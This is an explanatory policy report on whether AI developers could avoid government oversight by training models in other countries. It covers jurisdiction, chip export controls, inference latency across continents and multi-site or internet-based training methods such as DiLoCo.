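# Can AI Developers Escape Oversight by Training Models Abroad?

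## Training, inference and the question of where they run

A company that builds an AI model does two kinds of computing, often in different places. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) using a large body of data, and usually takes weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions. Governments have begun to write rules for both. But users don't need to be near the machines that trained a model, so a developer could in principle train it in a country with light rules and sell it in countries with stricter ones. Whether this avoids oversight depends partly on engineering and partly on law.

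### What training needs

In AI, "compute" means computing power, or an amount of computation. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, count it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. The unit for training compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In October 2023 a United States executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to notify the government of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of a top AI chip at the time, would need more than 3,000 years to reach that threshold. A hundred thousand such chips could reach it in twelve days if none were ever idle.

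During training, chips often have to wait for each other. Each chip handles part of the data or part of the model and calculates how the parameters should change. It then has to combine its result with those of the other chips before the next step can start. A training run repeats this exchange a huge number of times, so even small delays on the links add up and leave expensive chips idle. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are in different places. They note that AI clusters are usually in large data centers in practice, because this keeps communication overhead low.

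During training, the chips exchange data with one another, so they need to be close together. Users play no part in this exchange, so the cluster can be a continent away from the developer's customers. Training data goes in and a file of parameters comes out, which the developer can copy to a data center anywhere in the world. Brookings' scoping paper *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes training runs as "far less location-dependent" than inference.

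Power, cooling and network connections limit where a cluster can go, as *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) points out. A developer who needs a gigawatt can't use an island with a small power station, even if its laws are friendly.

Companies have a reason to run inference near users, who may notice the delay, called latency, as requests travel to a data center and answers travel back. According to Brookings, a nearby site also lowers the cost of moving data. Location can matter legally too, and cloud companies already let customers confine inference to a chosen region. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the inference stage, rates this option as deployable today and names OpenAI and Google among the vendors that offer it.

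Developers run inference for their own research as well as for customers, and Brookings counts that research as part of frontier development, with the same security concerns as training. The split between training and inference is also unclear. The International Energy Agency reported in 2026 that AI's energy use had "shifted decisively" toward inference, while a 2025 study by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI found no clear trend. A rule that covers only training therefore covers an uncertain share of AI computing.

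Compute governance means overseeing AI through its chips, data centers and cloud services. A government might focus on chips because they are physical objects and therefore easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which anyone can copy. Sastry and colleagues give four properties that make computing power useful for policy: big clusters are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to provide chips, officials can measure computing power in fairly objective units, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

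Compute governance is difficult because training, the most visible part of AI development, can take place in another country, and the trained model can then be brought back as a file.

### Four grounds for a state's authority

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over a place, person, company, product or act. More than one state can have jurisdiction over the same thing, as is usual with AI.

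A hypothetical developer has its owners and headquarters in country B. It rents a data center in country A, trains a model there, and sells access to customers in country C. The data center's chips come from a designer in country D.

Country A has the most obvious claim to authority, because the data center is on its soil. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, call this the territorial principle and describe it as the usual basis for authority over data centers. A developer that goes abroad to avoid one regulator therefore comes under the host country's authority. Brookings warns that host governments may have the legal power to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies of the United States have laws that don't always match American interests.

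Country B can rely on nationality, because international law lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. President Trump used this idea on November 20, 2026, when he said that American technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centers in other countries. ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026) reports that he gave no details and had not yet told his own officials, so for now the tax is only a threat. The company that runs the data center also has a nationality, which may bring in a fifth country, and some researchers want governments to use cloud companies as go-betweens for this reason.

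Country C has a claim because the sale happens there. It can set conditions for that sale, including conditions on how the developer trained the model. The EU's AI Act is the best-known law that takes this approach. The territorial principle, as Richardson and colleagues summarize it, also covers conduct elsewhere that has "substantial effects" inside the country.

Country D has no direct dealings with the developer, but it can attach conditions to the chips. The United States does this through export controls administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In November 2026 the bureau issued a rule on remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network by a customer who doesn't possess them. The rule's aim, according to BIS (2026), is to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Under its central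 requirement, described in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), suppliers need a licence for any data center, anywhere, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so a Chinese group can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule is thus based on the origin of the chip and the nationality of the customer, and the location of the data center hardly matters.

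*Beyond Training* cites work by Hawkins and colleagues that separates three levels of control over compute: the territory where it is located, the nationality of the provider and the nationality of the chip vendor. This helps a government that wants to know who could switch off its data centers, but it leaves out the market, which is probably the hardest of the four for a developer to give up.

Suppose the invented developer used to train at home in B and moved its training to A last year. The move gives A a territorial claim over the training and ends B's, but B still has authority over the company, C over the sales and D over the chips. To escape all three, the developer would have to do much more than train a model abroad. It would have to move its headquarters, give up its customers in C and find chips that D has no authority over.

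So the easy version of the escape story fails, at least on paper. There are two ways in which it might still succeed.

A state may not have used all the authority it has. If country B's statute covers only training inside B, a developer can avoid it by training in country A, even if international law would have allowed B to write a broader statute. Laws that reach further can also have gaps. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) observes that developers can easily move a model between countries, even though its training may have been legal in one and illegal in the other. The paper also cites an argument by Yew and colleagues that companies are likely to exploit the AI Act's geographical scope to keep serving European customers while avoiding the Act's requirements.

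The other is enforcement. Richardson and colleagues stress that a government that claims jurisdiction over a data center does not necessarily control it. Control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. In the example, B's inspectors can't enter a building in A without A's consent, though B can fine the head office. C can shut the product out of its market, but only after the training is over. D can refuse the next shipment of chips. It can also claim authority over chips that left years ago, though it has no simple way to take them back. The November rule claims this authority by giving data centers that already serve such customers 90 days to get a licence.

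### The worry, and the comparison with offshore finance

People who expect developers to escape oversight usually point to "regulatory arbitrage", the practice of placing each part of a business in whichever country has the most convenient rules for it. *Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023) gives the fullest comparison with finance. The offshore industry uses chains of trusts and shell companies to keep money out of reach of tax authorities and courts, and Nussbaum expects AI companies to find equally endless opportunities for "jurisdictional arbitrage" once countries regulate them effectively.

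Nussbaum gives the example of a firm that wants to produce misinformation for an election in a neighboring country, though its own country forbids this. A holding company in Bermuda licenses an algorithm from a firm in Ireland. It buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data center in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. No single regulator sees the whole arrangement. Nussbaum compares this to shipping, where owners register large ships in Panama or Liberia to avoid safety rules, taxes and labor standards elsewhere. Nussbaum argues that this should be even easier with software, because ships are big and easy to track.

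The argument works well for software, because a trained model is a file that people in any country can download once the developer publishes it. It is weaker for the training of the largest models. Changing a ship's flag or setting up a company in Guernsey takes paperwork, but moving a training cluster takes land, transformers, cooling and tens of thousands of chips that somebody has to agree to sell. Nussbaum partly concedes this, writing that the most effective systems belong to large firms with a lot to lose from irresponsible behavior. The essay's forecast depends on models becoming smaller and cheaper and spreading to firms with fewer scruples.

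In the shipping comparison, Nussbaum leaves out that countries responded to flags of convenience by inspecting foreign ships that came into port, whatever flag they flew. In the example of the invented developer, country C roughly corresponds to the port.

The election example is about the use of a model. The harm happens in the neighboring country, which would have a claim wherever the training took place. That country would struggle to find the people behind the shell companies and make them pay, but a rule about the location of training wouldn't help much with that.

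Supporters and opponents of regulation both warn that AI developers could move abroad, but for opposite purposes. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, want more oversight of compute, and say it must be multilateral or AI activity will migrate to places with "less stringent oversight". OpenAI has used the same prediction to argue for caution about regulating. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI warned that regulatory arbitrage will push AI development toward jurisdictions with minimal oversight. The paper disputes the underlying belief that safety rules slow developers down so much that a country must give them up to compete. Companies have an obvious interest in making this prediction, which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't make the prediction false.

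Governments also can't simply extend their laws to cover everything. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that they face a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation, where companies must comply with many incompatible regimes. Groups of like-minded countries might agree on common rules, but the stakes are high and their interests differ.

### Three reasons to train abroad

A developer may train in another country to get chips, electricity or lighter oversight. News reports and policy papers tend not to distinguish between these motives.

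The best-known motive for training abroad is access to chips. Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance have moved training to Southeast Asia to keep their access to powerful Nvidia chips, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*. The movement grew after April 2025, when the United States tightened its limits on sales to China. In November 2026, shortly before the new American rule came out, Chinese firms were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared losing that option, three people familiar with the matter said in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The rule these companies are working around governs who may use American hardware, not how to test a model or what to report about its dangers. China's government keeps its authority over Alibaba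 and ByteDance wherever they train.

A large AI data center can need gigawatts of electricity. In the United States, according to Brookings, developers face years of waiting for a grid connection in some areas, slow permits, shortages of equipment and skilled labor, and local opposition that has led some counties to stop construction altogether. Other countries offer cheap energy, quick permits and subsidies, and the Gulf states also bring a great deal of capital. The pressure to build abroad is uneven, though, because the United States is still among the fastest countries in the world at getting power to a new data center.

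Firms may move AI work abroad for reasons other than avoiding oversight of AI. Brookings includes "permissive siting regulation" among the Gulf's attractions, but the phrase refers to rules about where one may put up a building. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that taxes on data centers could lead firms to shift where they train and run models unless governments coordinate. A firm that moved to save on tax might still submit to the same safety tests as before.

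Lighter oversight here means avoiding duties that concern the model itself, such as evaluating it for dangerous abilities, reporting on it or holding it back. Nussbaum, OpenAI and Heim and colleagues all predict that developers will move to avoid these duties. Their predictions are a different kind of evidence from something that has already happened, such as the renting of a data center in Malaysia.

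If the United States dropped its chip controls, a company that went abroad for chips would have less reason to stay there. A company that left because it lacked electricity would come back for a faster grid connection. Neither would respond to a change in safety law. The presence of Chinese developers training in Southeast Asia, or of American data centers in Abu Dhabi, therefore does not show that anyone trains abroad to avoid safety rules.

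If a company can train a large model in a foreign data center to get chips, then the distance, contracts and engineering are manageable, and they would be just as manageable for a company trying to escape oversight. A developer may also escape its home country's safety law unintentionally, if it goes abroad only for electricity and the law applies only to training on home soil.

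## How far from users training and inference can be

The idea that inference has to be nearer to users than training assumes that users would notice the delay if their requests went to a distant data center. They would notice only if the delay were long compared with the time the model takes to answer, and both times are fairly easy to estimate.

### Signal delay and the length of an answer

Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* uses this speed to work out delays for a model running in Texas. An answer takes 12.5 milliseconds (ms) to reach New York, about 2,500 km away, and 50 ms to reach Tokyo, about 10,000 km away. The request has to make the same trip first, so the round trip takes 25 ms for New York and 100 ms for Tokyo.

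Real cables don't run in straight lines, and the equipment along them adds delay. Microsoft measured a median round-trip time of 131 ms between its data centers in Texas and Japan in mid-2024, about a third more than the theoretical minimum. The American telecoms company Verizon reported 112 ms across the Pacific in October 2026 and 70 ms across the Atlantic.

Writing the answer takes far longer than delivering it. Epoch AI estimates that leading models produce around 100 words a second, so a 1,000-word answer takes about ten seconds. The table compares this time with Microsoft's measurements.

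| Users near | Median round trip to Texas | Share of a ten-second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | about 37 ms | 0.4% |
| London | 108 ms | 1.1% |
| Tokyo | 131 ms | 1.3% |
| Singapore | 203 ms | 2.0% |
| Dubai | 213 ms | 2.1% |

This delay occurs only once per answer, however long the answer is, because the data center sends words as the model produces them, without waiting for the user's computer to confirm each one. A reader in Singapore gets the words a fifth of a second late, but at the same speed as a reader in Dallas. Epoch AI points out that even a data center on the Moon would add only about two seconds.

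An app's first request to a data center takes longer because the two computers must open a connection and agree on encryption keys before the app can send it. This usually adds two round trips, which raises the network delay between Singapore and Texas from about 0.2 seconds to about 0.6. Apps can avoid most of this extra delay by keeping the connection open between requests.

People also start reading before the answer is complete. Engineers therefore measure the time to first token, which is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. Distance looks more important on this measure. Cisco's *A Day in the Life of a Prompt White Paper* gives a typical wait of 350 ms, made up of 120 ms in a queue, 10 ms to convert the text into tokens, 180 ms for the model to process the prompt and 40 ms on the network. If the user is in Singapore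 and the model is in Texas, the network's part rises to about 200 ms and the total to about 510 ms, which is nearly 50% longer but still only about half a second. *SkyWalker* (2025), a paper on sharing requests between regions, also puts the delay between regions at up to 200 ms in typical cases.

### Moving the training data and the model

For training, what matters is how long it takes to send the data to the cluster and get the model back.

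Suppose a developer has 60 terabytes of training text, enough for 15 trillion tokens at four bytes each, and rents a link that carries 10 gigabits a second. Sending the text takes a little over 13 hours. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, so sending the trained model back takes about 27 minutes. Both transfers together take less than 14 hours, or about 0.6% of the length of a 90-day training run.

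The developer can also send the data before the rented chips become available, so the outward transfer uses no training time. Even over a link ten times slower, the two transfers would take less than six days.

A video collection a thousand times larger, at 60 petabytes, would take more than a year and a half to send over the 10-gigabit link. The developer would have to either rent a link a hundred times faster, which would take between five and six days, or ship the data on drives. The delay comes from the size of the collection, so sending it to the next town over the same link would take just as long.

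Training can be done far from users and from the developer's offices, but splitting one run across several sites is much harder.

### Queues in Amazon's cloud

In *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar (2026) tested whether the nearest data center always answers first, as it would if distance were the main cause of delay in inference. They used Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and sent requests from seven of Amazon's cloud regions to six regions that offered Claude 3 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. They measured the time to first token, repeating each measurement 40 times every 15 minutes for three days. They ran the test in August 2025 and again in January 2026, collecting more than 900,000 samples in total.

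Median response times were generally shorter between nearby regions, and shortest when a request stayed within its own region.

The slow requests followed a different pattern. Martin and Dogar looked at the 95th percentile, the wait that only one request in twenty exceeds. By this measure, London, Virginia and Oregon did much worse than the other regions, even for requests that started there. A customer in any of these three places would have best avoided the worst waits by sending the request to another continent.

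The likely reason is queuing. A data center has a limited number of chips, so when too many requests arrive at once, some have to wait. Cisco puts this wait at 5 to 20 ms under light load and at 50 to more than 300 ms under heavy load. Microsoft's median round trip between London and central India is about 125 ms. A request that would wait 300 ms in a London queue would therefore finish sooner if sent to India, as long as a chip there is free.

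Martin and Dogar's hourly results for London fit this explanation. The median wait for requests within London rose during the local daytime, when one would expect more customers, but stayed below the median for requests sent from London to Mumbai. Among the slowest tenth of requests, waits spiked within London but stayed fairly steady for Mumbai, which was faster at some hours. In the January run, the time needed to open a network connection barely changed, so the network probably did not cause the spikes. However, Martin and Dogar couldn't see inside Bedrock, so they inferred the queues from the delays.

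The study covers one small, old model. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, listed September 10, 2026 as the model's end-of-life date in several regions. The prompts were shorter than ten tokens, so the model had almost nothing to process before it replied. Longer prompts would take more time to process wherever the model ran, so distance would make up a smaller share of the wait. Queues might be longer for the larger Claude Opus 4.1, which Amazon offered in only three regions, but the study didn't measure those queues.

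The *Bedrock + Mantle Benchmark Report*, a page on an Amazon site, gives speeds for newer models on one day at the end of June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 took an average of 2.16 seconds to produce its first token and 5.62 seconds to finish a call. Its 95th percentile for the first token was 4.40 seconds. An extra 200 ms would add less than a tenth to the average wait for the first token and less than a twentieth to the 95th-percentile wait.

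The same benchmark compares regions, using five models that worked in all of them. The average time to first token ranged from 1.49 seconds in London to 1.96 in Singapore. The page doesn't give the tester's location, but the European regions were mostly the fastest and the Asian ones the slowest, which suggests the tester was in Europe. If the tester was in London, the 0.47-second gap would be almost exactly the time for three round trips to Singapore, the number needed to open a new secure connection and send a request, though this may be a coincidence. More than 40% of the benchmark's attempted calls failed or hit a gap in coverage, although nearly all of those to Opus 4.8 succeeded.

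Cloud companies already treat distance as one factor among several. Toniolo, Thorstenson and Dinesh (2026) argue in *GORGO* that the systems that assign requests to data centers should weigh network delay against queues and the time needed to process the prompt. They should also consider which data center has already processed the earlier part of a conversation, because it can reuse that work. On a synthetic set of long conversations, a system that weighed all these factors cut the 95th-percentile time to first token by 7% to 16% compared with simpler methods.

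Amazon's fast option for certain models is another sign that inference speed doesn't depend on proximity to the user. According to AWS's *Optimize model inference for latency*, customers could get the faster version of models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku only through a few regions in the United States. If speed did depend on proximity, Amazon would have had to offer this service near customers everywhere.

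Distance does cause problems when it separates machines working on the same answer. In *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar describe a system they built to use idle chips in other places. A small model at one site guesses the next few tokens, and a larger model elsewhere checks them. After each wrong guess, the small model can't be useful again until a full round trip between the sites is complete. The system worked well between sites about 15 ms apart, but at about 70 ms, across the United States, most of the benefit disappeared and some answers took longer. So inference can happen far from the user, but the chips that produce an answer generally need to be close together, much as they do in training.

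### Voice, vehicles and games

Some uses of AI require fast replies. A person talking to a voice assistant expects a reply within an ordinary pause, and a network delay of a fifth of a second takes up a noticeable part of that pause. *AI-Native 6G for Distributed Intelligence* (2026) emulated a real-time audio assistant on networks of varying quality. The first and last tokens both arrived later on worse networks, and the last token was especially late on a congested network.

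But that experiment is about bad mobile connections. A user on a congested network would have the same trouble even if the data center were across the street, so a voice service needs a good connection as well as a nearby model.

Epoch AI thinks distance matters "surprisingly little", except for autonomous vehicles and video games driven by AI. A car on a highway travels about six meters in 200 ms. In a game that draws 60 frames a second, a 200 ms delay means the player sees the result of each move twelve frames late. A car or robot should carry the model that steers it, since it might lose its connection, and then the location of the data center doesn't matter for steering. A game can rely on a data center, but it needs one nearby.

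The same kind of model can also need different response times depending on its use. Fierce Network's opinion piece *A reality check on AI latency* discusses the network company Cloudflare's example of AI-generated actors. A studio making a film can wait for the footage, but an interactive advertisement or augmented-reality scene has to respond at once.

### Agents that call a model many times

The best argument for keeping inference near users is that distance slows down agents, programs in which a model works through a task using tools such as a web browser or a database. The model chooses a step, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model in a new call. Each call depends on the last one, so the delays add up.

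Cisco gives the example of a task with 100 calls and a delay of 50 ms in each direction, which adds up to ten seconds of network delay. On most current hardware, this is 10% or less of the time spent on inference. On the fastest chips it reaches 25% to 45%, because the model runs faster while the network delay stays the same. Cisco thinks hardware in general may be this fast in two or three years.

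How much network delay slows an agent depends on the speed of the model. Suppose that a user and an agent program in Singapore make 50 calls to a model in Texas, and each call produces 300 tokens. At 200 ms per round trip, the network adds ten seconds to the task. Cisco's figures give about 310 ms per call for queuing and processing the prompt, and about 24 ms per token for Claude Opus 4.6. At those speeds, the 50 calls take a little over six minutes before network delay, so the ten seconds add less than 3%.

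A fast chip running a smaller open model needs only 0.47 ms per token, so the same 50 calls take about 23 seconds. The ten seconds on the network add 44% to that, which the user would notice.

Distance matters less when each call to a model takes longer. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) timed calls to models from OpenAI, Google and Together AI with answers of 64 to 1,024 tokens, and longer answers tended to take more time. Network delay therefore adds little to the total time of an agent that writes a long program in each call, but much more to that of an agent that makes hundreds of tiny decisions in separate calls.

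The developer can often avoid sending all 50 calls across the ocean by running the agent program and its tools in the same data center as the model. Only the user's request and the final answer then have to cross, so the network adds 0.2 seconds instead of ten. An agent that writes and tests code on a rented machine can work this way, and the user might never know which continent the machine is on.

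Other tools have to stay near the user, as when an agent edits files on a laptop or queries a bank's database that isn't allowed to leave Singapore. Moving the agent program to Texas doesn't help in these cases and can add delay. If each of the 50 steps needs five database queries, one after another, 250 requests cross the Pacific and the network delay grows to 50 seconds. An agent program in Singapore would make those queries locally and send only its requests to the model across the ocean. The tool may also be in a third place, so an agent that reads European websites for a user in Singapore gains little from a model near the user.

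Cisco sells network equipment, and its paper has a commercial purpose. It says network delay is "largely irrelevant" today, but tells service providers that the coming need for inference near users is "an opportunity that should not be missed". The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on models getting much faster while the agent program stays far from them, and developers would have a strong incentive to move the program closer.

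Akamai's *Solving AI Inference Latency with Distributed Cloud* claims that fast inference requires servers spread over many locations, while large central sites are good for training. Akamai runs a distributed network of this kind. It cites a survey in which 30% of companies in the early stages of using AI gave priority to proximity, compared with 77% of those using it in their core business. The survey is evidence of what customers want, but it doesn't show how much time proximity would save them. Akamai also blames delays before the first token on queues at busy chips, but a customer can avoid a queue by using any data center with free chips, including a distant one.

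### What is left of the difference

Inference for written answers can run almost as far from users as training can. Serving chat users in Singapore from Texas, or the reverse, adds about a fifth of a second to each request. Agents that work for minutes or hours can also run far from users if their tools are near the model. Distance matters more for inference than for training when the product is live voice, a game or a fast agent that depends on local tools, and this difference will grow if models get faster.

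Training and inference also differ in how much they depend on a reliable connection. A training cluster needs an outside connection mainly at the start and end of a run, so the run can continue if a cable breaks in between. An inference service needs its connection all the time, and users notice at once when it fails. *HACO* (Li and Du, 2026) mentions damage to undersea cables in the Red Sea as an example of how such events affect cloud services. A company serving customers from another continent would want more than one cable route, and probably a second data center.

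*SkyWalker* points out that spreading inference across several regions also protects a provider against a shortage of chips in any one of them, but those regions needn't be near the users. A developer that can train a model in a foreign data center could usually answer most of its customers' questions from there too, so regulators who target inference can't rely on the need to be near users to keep that computing in their own country.

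## One training run spread over several data centers

A developer that can't get enough power or chips in one place could spread a single training run over several data centers, possibly in several countries. This is harder than training at one distant site, because the data centers have to exchange data throughout the run.

### Why chips have to exchange updates

At each step of training, chips combine their calculations of the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each parameter. The simplest way to divide this work is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and calculates a gradient from its own share of the step's data. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same change. Without the averaging, the copies would drift apart because each would learn only from its own data.

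The largest models don't fit on one chip, so developers also divide the model itself. Chips that share a layer have to exchange intermediate results many times within a step. Standard training methods assume delays of under ten microseconds, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) in *Agora*. A signal takes five microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so these exchanges have to stay within a building or a campus. Data parallelism needs only one exchange per step, so it is the natural choice for dividing work between distant sites.

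Since the groups wait for each other, one broken chip can hold up the whole run. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A run spread over several sites has these failures too, plus any in the links between sites.

### How much bandwidth a split run needs

Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters, and each step takes ten seconds. At two bytes per parameter, each site has to send the other 2 terabytes of updates whenever they synchronize. The table gives the link speed needed in each direction. The middle column assumes that the sites keep computing during the transfer. The last column assumes that they stop and wait, and that the waiting adds no more than 5% to the computing time.

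| Sites synchronize | Link speed if computing continues | Link speed if computing stops |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1.6 terabits a second | 32 terabits a second |
| Every 100 steps | 16 gigabits a second | 320 gigabits a second |

Sites that synchronize every step can't keep computing throughout the transfer, because each step starts from the result of the last one. They would need a transfer speed between the two figures in the first row.

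Each exchange between sites would take about 27 minutes on a rented 10-gigabit link. If the sites synchronized after every step and waited for each exchange to finish, a 90-day run would take almost 40 years. Synchronizing every hundred steps would cut this to about 234 days. If the developer also compressed the updates to a quarter of their size, each exchange would take under seven minutes and could happen in the background during the 17 minutes of computing between exchanges, without delaying the run.

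Distance adds little to these times. Microsoft measured a round trip of 131 milliseconds between Texas and Japan, which is just over 1% of a ten-second step. Finding a long-distance link with enough capacity is harder.

### DiLoCo and its successors

In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. All sites start with the same parameters, and each trains alone on its own data for a number of steps. The sites then compare how far each parameter has moved. If θ is the shared starting value, θₘ is the new value at site m and there are M sites, the average change is

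Δ = (1/M) Σ (θₘ − θ).

If a parameter starts at 1.00 and reaches 0.90 at one site and 0.96 at the other, the average change is −0.07, and simple averaging would restart both sites from 0.93. DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. In its inventors' tests, this gave much better models than simple averaging.

Training with infrequent exchanges between sites isn't mathematically the same as ordinary training, so it can produce a worse model. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the method's inventors could leave up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. The loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight hurt the model about as much as cutting training compute by a third, and a simple extrapolation suggests 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single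 cluster.

Streaming DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in January 2025, divides the parameters into fragments and synchronizes one fragment at a time. The link then carries a steady flow of data instead of a large burst, and the sites can keep training during the transfer. The researchers also reduced each number in the updates from 16 bits to 4.

The sites still had to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed most of this waiting. Each group of chips, called a learner, sends its fragments to a central program. The program merges whatever arrives within a short window and sends the result back, while the learners keep training. A learner that breaks down can rejoin later.

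The experiments compared eight learners with ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0% on text tests, against 67.8% with ordinary training, and 55.3% on image tests, against 56.2%. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on much more data scored slightly higher on both. These results are better than the earlier loss at eight sites would suggest. With sixteen learners, the models did slightly worse.

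Most of these experiments simulated the failures and the network, but in one, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. The technical paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth. The run was also about as fast as the same method in one data center, which is a more useful result.

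Compression has limits too. In Google's tests, sending 4 bits per number instead of 16 raised the model's error by 0.09%, but sending 2 bits raised it by 32%. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated long-distance fiber links and found that a tiny network trained to completion needed 5 bits. For a small language model, 1 bit was enough early in training, but Reddy did not measure what it would need later.

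### What companies do across sites

Google has split the training of its main models between buildings. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google used data parallelism to train Gemini 2.5 across several buildings, and suggests that there were two to four, close together. In May 2025, Nvidia tested a much longer link by training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

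Microsoft has said it wants to connect its AI data centers so they can train models together across "multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions". In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel of the research company SemiAnalysis puts Microsoft's deals with fiber companies at more than $10 billion. He takes the deals as a sign that Microsoft and OpenAI have worked out how to train across sites, though the fiber could also have other uses. In *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training*, Microsoft researchers present Atlas, a system for such training, and cite the difficulty of getting enough power at one site.

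None of these examples involves a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) trained across a national border. Only Google's clearly involves a released frontier model, and the buildings it used were probably close together.

### Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt run

Epoch AI designed a training run spread over 23 data centers in the eastern United States to find out whether a company could train a much larger model without one huge site. Each data center would stand near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of dedicated fiber would join them in a ring. Together they would use 10 gigawatts and perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. That is roughly 100 times the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run when Epoch AI published the study in October 2025.

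The plan assumes ordinary synchronization at every step, without DiLoCo. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and each step would take about five seconds. Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second for each exchange, so that the run would take at most five days longer than at one site. A signal takes only 24 milliseconds to travel the whole ring. The rest of the quarter second is for sending the data, which requires a link of 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) a second between neighboring sites.

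Fiber and switches for this network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers. A company that can already pay for the chips could therefore afford the plan.

The same design would be much harder to build between continents. Each link would need thirty times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable that carries 200 terabits a second. A developer with sites on both sides of an ocean would probably train a smaller model or synchronize less often.

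### Training over the ordinary internet

Some smaller companies train models on chips pooled from many owners and connected over the ordinary internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run by computation, among those with published figures. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They alternated between training separately for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time.

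The participants' connections were no faster than a good home or office line, at 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. To fit the updates through, each participant sent only 64 of every 4,096 changes, at 2 bits each. Each participant also kept a record of what it had left out and added this to later updates, which may be why such heavy compression worked here when using 2 bits did so badly in Google's test.

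Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. It did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests, including HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much text. But it dates from 2023, so a similar score is far from the frontier in 2026.

Pluralis Research trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer chips. Avraham and colleagues report that the run was 63% as efficient as one on data center chips. Each machine held only part of the model, so contributors didn't need a chip big enough for all of it.

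TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that Macrocosmos has since trained a larger model, the 100-billion-parameter Orion-100B, on 48 Nvidia A100 chips in five American data centers, at about 65% of the speed of centralized training. The article calls it the largest decentralized run ever announced, which may be true by parameter count. But 48 A100s would need more than a year at full speed to match the computation used to train Covenant-72B. The conditions were also easier, since Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* leaves mixed hardware and open participation for future work.

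The table compares the total computation used in four training runs conducted over the internet with that used for Grok 4. The Grok 4 figure is Epoch AI's estimate. The other figures use the common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter for each token.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP | Grok 4's compute is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 times |
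| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | 1,700 times |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 1,100 times |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | 19,000 times |

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. The 2026 runs with published figures fall short of that pace. Covenant-72B used no more compute than the top of the range Epoch AI had already given for the largest internet runs. Grok 4 is also more than a year old, so internet runs are probably even further behind the newest frontier models.

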